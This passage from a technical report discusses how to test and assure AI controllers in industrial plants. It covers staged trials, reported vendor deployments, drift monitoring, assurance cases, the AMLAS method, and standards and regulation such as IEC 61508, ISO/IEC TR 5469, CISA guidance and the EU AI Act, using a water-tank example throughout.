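| Hardware in the loop | The AI has passed all of them in simulation | A command arrives too late, or the backup fails to take over |
| Shadow mode | The backup has taken over 299 times without a failure | The AI proposes a target that the hazard analysis lists as unsafe |
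| Advice to operators | Three months of proposals, including a maintenance period, contain no unsafe target | An operator follows bad advice, or operators respond to alarms more slowly than before |
| Limited authority | Operators have practised taking over, and engineers have tested the plant's own safety layers | The interlock or the separate switch has to act |
| Closed loop over the full range | A year at limited authority supports the demand rate used in the hazard calculation | Demands exceed that rate, or the plant or the model changes |

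Bad controllers cost least to discard in simulation. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) describes AI agents that ran a simulated chemical process. In one group of 58 agents with direct control, only two kept constraint violations below 5% of observed states, and the best broke a constraint in 1.54% of states. Agents that could only adjust an existing operating recipe broke none in batches from 50 starting conditions. These results are a good reason to limit an AI's authority, but with only 50 clean batches, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of future batches with a violation is still 5.8%.

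The pass marks have to specify whether a limit applies on average or at every moment, because a tank can have an acceptable average water level and still overflow. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) notes that standard methods mostly meet limits only on average, while process plants typically need them met at every moment, both in training and in use.

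In shadow mode, the AI runs on live plant data but its outputs have no effect. This exposes it to real noise, missing data and unusual days, but cannot show how its actions would change the plant. Suppose the AI proposes a target 1 centimetre above the current one every minute. The shadow-mode log would contain only small proposals that look harmless, but in closed loop the target would climb from 2 metres to its limit of 2.4 metres in 40 minutes.

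At the advice stage, an operator decides whether to act on the AI's suggestions, so the results reflect the operator and the AI together. If operators always reject the AI's worst suggestions, the results may make it look more reliable than it would be acting alone. Engineers should therefore record rejected advice as well as accepted advice.

Limited authority might mean that the AI can set a target only between 1.9 and 2.1 metres, during the day, with an operator present. Three months without a demand on the separate switch would still be consistent with up to 12 demands a year at 95% confidence, and a full year without one would be consistent with up to three. The hazard calculation should use those figures instead of zero. They may still be too low once the AI can use its full range, so each extension of authority needs its own trial.

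### What companies report from working plants

Several companies have put AI into working plants. The best-documented trial began when the automation company Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let a reinforcement-learning controller run a distillation column in Japan. Yokogawa (2022) reports that it ran for 35 consecutive days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The controller moved valves that operators had previously adjusted by hand because conventional control methods could not cope with the conditions.

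The companies prepared for the trial in stages over about a year and a half. They trained the AI on a simulator built from the plant's design, then checked it against past operating data, including periods when problems had occurred. Next, they ran it on live data and asked experienced operators whether its instructions were acceptable. Before giving the AI control, they planned how to respond if it malfunctioned, and they kept the existing interlocks in place.

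Yokogawa (2023) describes a longer test at the same plant, by then owned by ENEOS Materials. The AI ran the column for almost a year, while outside temperatures varied by about 40°C, and the owner then formally adopted it. Yokogawa (2025) reports that several such agents now control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia.

Petuum, an American AI company, took a more restricted approach in cement production. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2020) report in *Validate and Enable Machine Learning in Industrial AI* that the company's system was working at two of the world's largest cement factories. The AI chooses set-points within limits, and conventional control logic takes over when readings leave their permitted range. For example, if a grinding mill vibrates too much, that logic keeps the feed rate near its minimum.

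Operators make the decisions in two other deployments. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* describes software that recommends settings for a distillation process. BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI* describes a Honeywell system that alerts operators to coming problems at a Texas refinery.

| Plant | AI's authority | Safeguards | Duration | Reported result |
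|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSR, later ENEOS Materials | Moves valves on one column | Existing interlocks, plan for AI malfunctions | 35 days, then almost a year | 40% less steam than manual control |
| Aramco Fadhili | Controls acid gas removal | Existing safety functions | Not stated | 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power |
| Two cement factories | Chooses set-points | Limits and conventional logic | Not stated | In use at both |
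| Evonik | Recommends settings | Operators review them | Since late 2024 | 6% less steam a day on average |
| TotalEnergies Port Arthur | Forecasts problems | Operators decide | Pilot, length not stated | Five events forecast, on average 12 minutes before an alarm |

All these results come from the companies involved, and Evonik's own researchers wrote its journal paper. The Japanese government's subsidy for the JSR project is not an independent check of the results. Trade articles can drop a company's caveats. Yokogawa defines its AI as able to handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent", but Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* states without that qualification that the agents can adapt to scenarios outside their training.

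These deployments should meet the same standards as the tank test. If the JSR controller had no failures in its 840 hours, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is one every 12 days. A year without a failure would lower the limit to about three a year. The deployments are achievements for a process that people had to control by hand. But their results do not support the 2022 claim that the trial "confirmed" safe use, because dangerous failures have to be much rarer than these limits.

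The reported savings also need a clear baseline. Yokogawa's 40% saving is a share of the steam previously used to maintain the column's liquid level, which may be only part of the plant's steam use. Evonik compares steam use before and after operators got the software, so other changes at the plant could explain some of the 6%. The five correct forecasts at Port Arthur mean little without the number of false forecasts and missed events.

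A field trial like JSR's has a great advantage over a testbed because the AI controls a real column, with real weather and real sensors. But the trial does not show that the AI would work on a different column. It also does not show whether the AI was safe by itself or only because the interlocks repeatedly intervened, since the published accounts do not say how often the interlocks acted. Yokogawa's statement that "basically, no human intervention was required" is too vague to show how many times people intervened.

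Companies have little reason to announce trials that failed, so these cases don't show how often such projects succeed. An outside assessor with access to the full logs could provide much stronger evidence by counting interlock actions, operator overrides and periods when the AI was disconnected.

### Watching for drift

A model can become less accurate after deployment without any visible fault. Zou and colleagues trained part of their system on data from June, when one signal mostly stayed around 60 and never exceeded 70. In August, it reached the 80s. The software treated these valid readings as errors, and the models performed very poorly for hours. The team found the problem during validation, before deployment. A brief final trial could have missed it, yet they write that the last step before automatic control takes very little time.

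The case also shows a danger in cleaning data. The system replaces outliers with the last normal value, so an unusual reading that signals a real hazard could disappear before it reaches the AI. By default, it fills gaps in a similar way, which can make a lost connection look like a steady plant. Another company rule rejects a stretch of data if more than 25% of its readings are outside the sensor's valid range, but a frozen value can stay within that range. The raw readings therefore need to go directly to the alarms and safety layers.

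Engineers can detect drift by tracking the model's errors. Suppose the tank's AI forecasts the water level an hour ahead, with errors that average zero and typically vary by 2 centimetres. The average of 100 independent errors would typically vary by 0.2 centimetres. If engineers investigate whenever that average is more than 0.6 centimetres from zero, they will get a false alarm about once every four years and have a 98% chance of noticing a constant 1-centimetre error within about four days.

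Successive errors are rarely independent, so a real monitor would need more data. Detecting drift after four days would also be far too late to prevent an overflow, so drift detection cannot replace a safety layer. Because controllers can mask wear, engineers should also monitor the valve's position.

### Retraining and incident records

Retraining the model to correct for drift creates a new controller, so any proof about the old network's outputs no longer applies. Engineers have to repeat the verification and fault tests, then run the new version in shadow mode beside the old one. Evidence about the separate switch and the backup remains valid if the AI's authority and the plant are unchanged. A system that retrains itself continuously would leave no time for these checks, so it is safer to collect data continuously but install new versions only after approval.

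New training data can have gaps that the old data did not. If the AI has kept the tank's level between 1.9 and 2.1 metres for a year, the latest data contain almost nothing about higher levels. A model trained only on that year could control the tank better in normal operation but worse in an emergency. Engineers should keep older data and the original fault tests, along with a copy of the previous model in case they need to restore it.

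When a plant changes, the evidence for its AI controller needs to be reassessed, even if the model stays the same. Yokogawa says the same AI could stay in use after modifications at the ENEOS plant, and presents this as a sign of robustness. That is encouraging, but the earlier months of operation were evidence about the unmodified plant. How much of that evidence carries over depends on what changed. A new valve might require new timing tests, whereas repainting a vessel hardly matters.

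Incident records show whether the assumptions behind the trials still hold. They should include every alarm, takeover, override and rejected stretch of data, with the model version and the plant's condition at the time. They should also include the number of hours the AI spent in control, which is needed to calculate incident rates. Near misses should be included because they are more common than accidents and can reveal the same weakness.

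Suppose the hazard calculation allows one demand a year on the tank's separate switch, and the record shows two in six months. If the true rate were one a year, the chance of at least two demands in that time would be 9%, so this could be bad luck. But two demands are also consistent with a rate of up to 12.6 a year. The engineers should reduce the AI's authority while they investigate, and recalculate the risk with the higher rate.

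## Assurance cases, standards and official guidance

After its trials, the tank system would have a hazard analysis, a proof about one neural network, 299 takeovers by the backup and at least a year of incident records. Someone then has to judge whether this evidence shows that the system is safe enough to keep. An assurance case sets out the reasoning behind that judgement as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

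### How a case joins the evidence

An assurance case starts from a claim, for example that the tank will overflow no more than once in 1,000 years while the AI chooses its target level. The context defines what the claim covers, such as the tank's filling rate, the version of the model and the range of targets that the PLC accepts. If the waterworks fits a bigger pump, the context changes and engineers have to re-examine the claim. In the argument, engineers break the claim into smaller ones and explain why the main claim follows from them. Evidence, such as a test report or a maintenance record, supports each smaller claim. Engineers often draw the case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

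A good case also records defeaters, which are doubts that would undermine it if true. Suppose a 72-hour log supports the claim that the AI rarely sends the tank towards an overflow. If the AI does so repeatedly in a later trial, the claim is false. If the log counted a crashed AI as working, the evidence is wrong. Even an accurate log is weak evidence about the plant if it came from a simulator without a sticking valve. The team has to answer each doubt with further evidence, weaken the claim, or state that the doubt remains.

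### A short case for the tank

The target of one overflow in 1,000 years could come from three figures: one demand a year on the separate high-level switch, a switch that fails on one demand in 100, and an overflow pipe that is blocked one time in ten. Multiplying them gives 0.001 overflows a year. The case also has to cover disinfection.

| Claim | Support from the testbed report | Still missing |
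|---|---|---|
| The PLC carries out accepted targets in time | 10,000 commands, none later than 200 ms | Timing checks on the plant's own network and valve |
| The AI sends the tank towards overflow at most once a year | 72 hours and 20 faults without a failure | A far longer record, and a comparison of the simulator with the plant |
| The switch and its valve fail on at most one demand in 100 | None | Tests of the plant's own switch and valve |
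| The overflow pipe is blocked at most one time in ten | None | Inspections and a flow test |
| The AI, switch and pipe do not fail for a shared reason | None | A search for shared sensors, power supplies and design errors |
| Water gets 45 minutes with chlorine at all times | None | Tests at the morning peak |
| These claims stay true when the plant or model changes | None | Drift monitoring and rules for retraining |

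The testbed report provides evidence for only two of the seven claims. Its best evidence is for the claim about timing, which matters least for a tank that responds so slowly. For the claim about the AI's demands on the switch, the zero-failure bound is about 365 a year, but the assurance case requires a bound of one a year. The high anomaly-detection score supports none of the claims, because none of them relies on the detector.

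Evidence for every branch would still leave the whole case uncertain, because small doubts about each claim add up. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure of each of the seven claims. If no two claims can be false together, the chance that one is false is 7 × 5%, or 35%, so the assessor can be only 65% sure that the whole case holds. A case with many branches therefore needs strong evidence for each, or a design in which some claims can be false without causing an accident.

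### Confirmation bias and its remedies

People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, made this criticism in "The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation" (2011). She recommended that engineers instead try to show that the system is unsafe, because that makes them more likely to find its flaws.

The best-known example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review published in 2009, concluded that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, after decades of flying. The case left about 40% of the hazards open, much like the five empty branches in the tank's case, but people still treated the work as complete.

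Defenders of assurance cases reply that the problem lies in how people write and review them. They recommend using independent reviewers and recording explicit counter-arguments as defeaters. The waterworks could give an outside engineer the seven claims about the tank, without the test results, and ask for every reason the claims might be false. The team would then have to answer each one. Because the engineer would not know which tests went well, the results could not influence the list of reasons.

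A reviewer's independence alone is a weak safeguard. Haddon-Cave criticised the Nimrod project's independent adviser for supporting the safety case without properly checking the work behind it. A reviewer also needs time, access to the raw logs and the power to block approval. There is little experimental evidence that assurance cases, even when reviewed under these conditions, produce safer systems than checklists or detailed rules. However, they do make gaps easier to see, which may be enough to justify writing them.

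### AMLAS and the learned component

The tank's case treats the AI as a single component. To examine that component in more detail, engineers can use AMLAS, a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns machine learning. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues published it at the University of York in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). According to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, the method has six stages and a set of safety case patterns, which are reusable arguments that engineers complete for their own system. The table applies the stages to an AI that forecasts the morning's peak outflow and sets the tank's target level accordingly.

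| Stage | Work on the tank |
|---|---|
| Scope | Use the hazard analysis to decide what safety depends on the forecast |
| Requirements | State how wrong the forecast may be, and how often |
| Data | Collect records that include heatwaves, holidays and burst mains |
| Learning | Record why the developers chose this model and these settings |
| Verification | Test the model on mornings that the developers did not use |
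| Deployment | Check it with the plant's own meters, and monitor it in use |

The second stage turns a statement about water into a statement about a model. At a peak outflow of 4 centimetres a minute, 45 minutes of contact with chlorine requires a level of 1.8 metres. If the AI forecasts 3.6 centimetres a minute, which is 10% too low, and multiplies by 45, it sets a target of 1.62 metres, which gives about 40 minutes of contact. To allow for errors of this size, it has to multiply its forecast by 50. The forecast must then never, or only very rarely, be more than 10% too low.

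The engineers have to put a number on "very rarely". If they require the forecast to be good enough on 999 mornings in 1,000, they need 2,995 mornings without a bad forecast, according to the formula for successes in a row. That is more than eight years of data from one waterworks, during which its customers' habits will have changed. If they require 99 mornings in 100, they need 299 mornings, or about ten months. They could accept this weaker requirement if the PLC independently raised its lower limit for the target as the outflow grew. Engineers can thus use AMLAS to find an unrealistic demand on the model early enough to change the design.

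The Centre for Assuring Autonomy describes the resulting safety cases as compelling, but it developed the method itself, and a team can fill in a pattern carelessly. AMLAS also deals mainly with models trained in advance on labelled examples, so a controller that learns by trial and error needs an adapted version. AMLAS covers only the learned component, but the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, describes a companion method called SACE, whose eight stages cover the whole system in its surroundings. The claims about the switch, the pipe and the shared sensors belong at the whole-system level.

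### What functional-safety standards say about AI

Engineers usually build the conventional parts of such a case on IEC 61508, the standard that defines the SIL bands. Its 2010 edition mentions AI as a way for running software to correct its own faults, and marks the technique as not recommended from SIL 2 upwards. A designer can still use the technique and give reasons for doing so. The recommendation applies to software inside a safety function. An AI that only chooses the tank's target level is outside that function, provided that the switch is truly separate.

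The standard fits neural networks poorly for a more basic reason. Engineers who follow it write down what the software must do and trace each requirement to a piece of the design and to a test. A trained network has no line of code that corresponds to a requirement such as "keep enough water for the morning peak". Its behaviour comes from millions of examples and adjustments, so engineers can learn almost nothing about whether it will behave well by inspecting the code that runs it.

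*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024), a technical report from the two main international standards bodies, covers three situations: AI that performs a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions.

The report also classifies each use of AI by its connection to the safety function:

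- Level A covers AI inside the safety-related system. In A1 the AI can make automated decisions about the system's function, and in A2 it cannot, as when it only runs diagnostics.
- Level B covers AI that engineers use only during development, with the same division into B1 and B2.
- Level C covers AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly.
- Level D covers AI that engineers have separated so well that it cannot affect the safety function.

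The tank's AI is probably at level C, because its bad targets create demands on the switch. Calling it level D would require proof that no target could create such a demand.

A separate classification concerns the technology. Class I contains AI that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards, such as a small model with a few readable rules. For Class II, existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify other methods that establish the necessary properties. For Class III, nobody knows of an adequate set of methods. A small neural network with a proved output limit might be in Class II. A language model that directly controlled a valve would be hard to place outside Class III.

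ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report, which contains information but no requirements, so a vendor cannot comply with it as it can with IEC 61508. BSI, the British standards body, still listed the report as current in August 2026.

ISO and IEC are preparing a stronger document, the technical specification TS 22440, in three parts. Part 1 will contain requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. The plan for the series keeps the three situations from TR 5469 and adds general material on how security threats can affect safety, as well as details specific to machine learning. The Part 1 project dates from May 2024, and the comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. No part appears to have been published by early October 2026, so a vendor who claims to meet TS 22440 is probably referring to a draft.

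All these documents are voluntary unless a law, a licence or a contract requires them, but they can matter even when voluntary. For example, HSE treats IEC 61511 as good practice for British process plants, so a site that departs from it will probably have to justify its own method.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

Nine agencies from seven countries have also published advice specifically for plants that want to use AI. They include the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Australia's cyber security centre and their British, Canadian, German, Dutch and New Zealand counterparts. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises operators to start testing on equipment built for tests, where low-fidelity versions allow quick changes. It recommends then moving to more realistic set-ups, including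 hardware in the loop, and trying the AI in production only after "sufficient testing" elsewhere.

The agencies add that virtual controllers can speed up testing when testers do not need to model physical effects. Much of the tank's assurance case would need that modelling. Virtual PLCs are enough to test whether the system rejects a target of 2.5 metres, but the time left before an overflow depends on the water and the valve.

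The agencies advise operators to set thresholds at which a plant with AI in production returns to non-AI control, for example when the AI's outputs fall below performance or safety limits. The tank could return to a fixed target level of two metres whenever two level sensors disagree by more than 5 centimetres. The agencies also advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because of concerns about safety and delay. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. They consider language models almost certainly unsuitable for safety decisions and acknowledge that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards that critical infrastructure requires.

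This is sound advice, and the order of testing resembles the staged trials described earlier. But the agencies do not say how much testing is enough, where to set a threshold, or how much active control is too much. A waterworks could run the 72-hour tank test, decide that was enough, and believe it had followed the guidance.

The worked example in CISA's guidance has the same weakness. It describes an AI that predicts failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The business goals are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in equipment effectiveness. But the example gives no figures for the requirements that matter most for reliability, which are that failure detection must be "reliable" and false alarms "rare". The only risk it lists is that the company replaces equipment too early, and it leaves out the risk that the AI misses a failure.

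The agencies had good reason to avoid universal figures, since a limit that suits a generator could be unsafe for a dam. But they could have advised each operator to write down its own figures before testing. They come close to this on alarms, where they advise operators to compare the expected number of false positives with how often real problems occur. An operator can set a limit on false alarms directly from that comparison.

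Nobody has to follow any of this. The guidance itself creates no requirements, and the agencies describe all actions taken under it as voluntary.

### Safety components under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act does impose binding duties for high-risk systems, which include AI intended as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic and in critical digital infrastructure. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027. In the preamble, the European Union partly blames the delay on late technical standards, which were supposed to show companies how to comply.

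| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| AI safety components in the listed infrastructure | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in most products under EU safety law, such as pressure equipment | From 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | EU machinery law applies in place of most of the Act |
| High-risk AI already in service when the duties start | Only after a significant change in its design |
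| High-risk AI intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, even if already in service |

A private waterworks that installs its AI in November 2027 may therefore have none of these duties until it significantly changes the design. Whether retraining the model counts as such a change could become important.

Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?*, a legal commentary, lists the main duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping and human oversight. The documentation must show that the system complies, so an assurance case would be a natural way to organise it. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness but sets no failure rate or number of test hours.

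On a plain reading, the European Union's amendment seems to treat the tank's AI as a safety component, although this is unclear. The amendment excludes AI used solely for performance optimisation and similar purposes unrelated to safety, but includes any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety. The tank's AI optimises the water level, and too low a target at the morning peak would make the water unsafe.

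The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), by contrast, limit safety components in infrastructure to AI that directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity, for example by detecting dangerous conditions or triggering a safe stop. They exclude optimisation tools. However, water with too little chlorine contact can make people ill without damaging the tank. The Commission published the draft in May, before the amendment became law, and does not appear to have adopted a final version yet. It acknowledges that its guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

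Several other parts of the European Commission's draft would affect AI in industrial control:

- The duties apply only where a member state has identified the operator as a critical entity. Two waterworks could run the same AI on identical tanks and have different legal duties.
- AI used solely for cybersecurity is outside the category, so many intrusion detectors would be exempt however badly they performed. AI that detects abnormal behaviour in the infrastructure's operation can be inside it.
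- A requirement for an operator to approve the AI's decisions does not by itself remove a system from the high-risk category.
- Assessors should consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. One example exempts a maintenance tool for gas pipelines partly because the existing safety systems keep working independently of it.

The treatment of backups gives companies a welcome legal reason to build independent safety layers, but also a reason to claim independence they have not tested. The tank's high-level switch is a backup against overflow but not against disinfection failures, so an assessor would have to consider each hazard separately.

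### What a nuclear regulator asks for

Licence Condition 14 already requires operators of British nuclear sites to have adequate arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) enforces the condition. ONR's guidance for inspectors, which is not law, describes what they should expect when a safety system depends on software.

Operators should demonstrate what ONR calls production excellence, which means showing that the developers followed suitable standards and practices from specification to final testing. People independent of the developers should then examine and test the finished product. Good results from these tests do not excuse poor development, and ONR expects operators to do additional work to compensate for any weaknesses in the development process.

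A supplier's testbed report would count towards the developers' own evidence, however many hours it covered, and the operator would still need the independent examination. Evidence about a neural network's development would also be hard to produce, because the developers did not write its rules and cannot trace them to a specification. A nuclear operator would therefore find it much easier to keep the AI out of the safety system and make its safety case for a conventional shutdown function.
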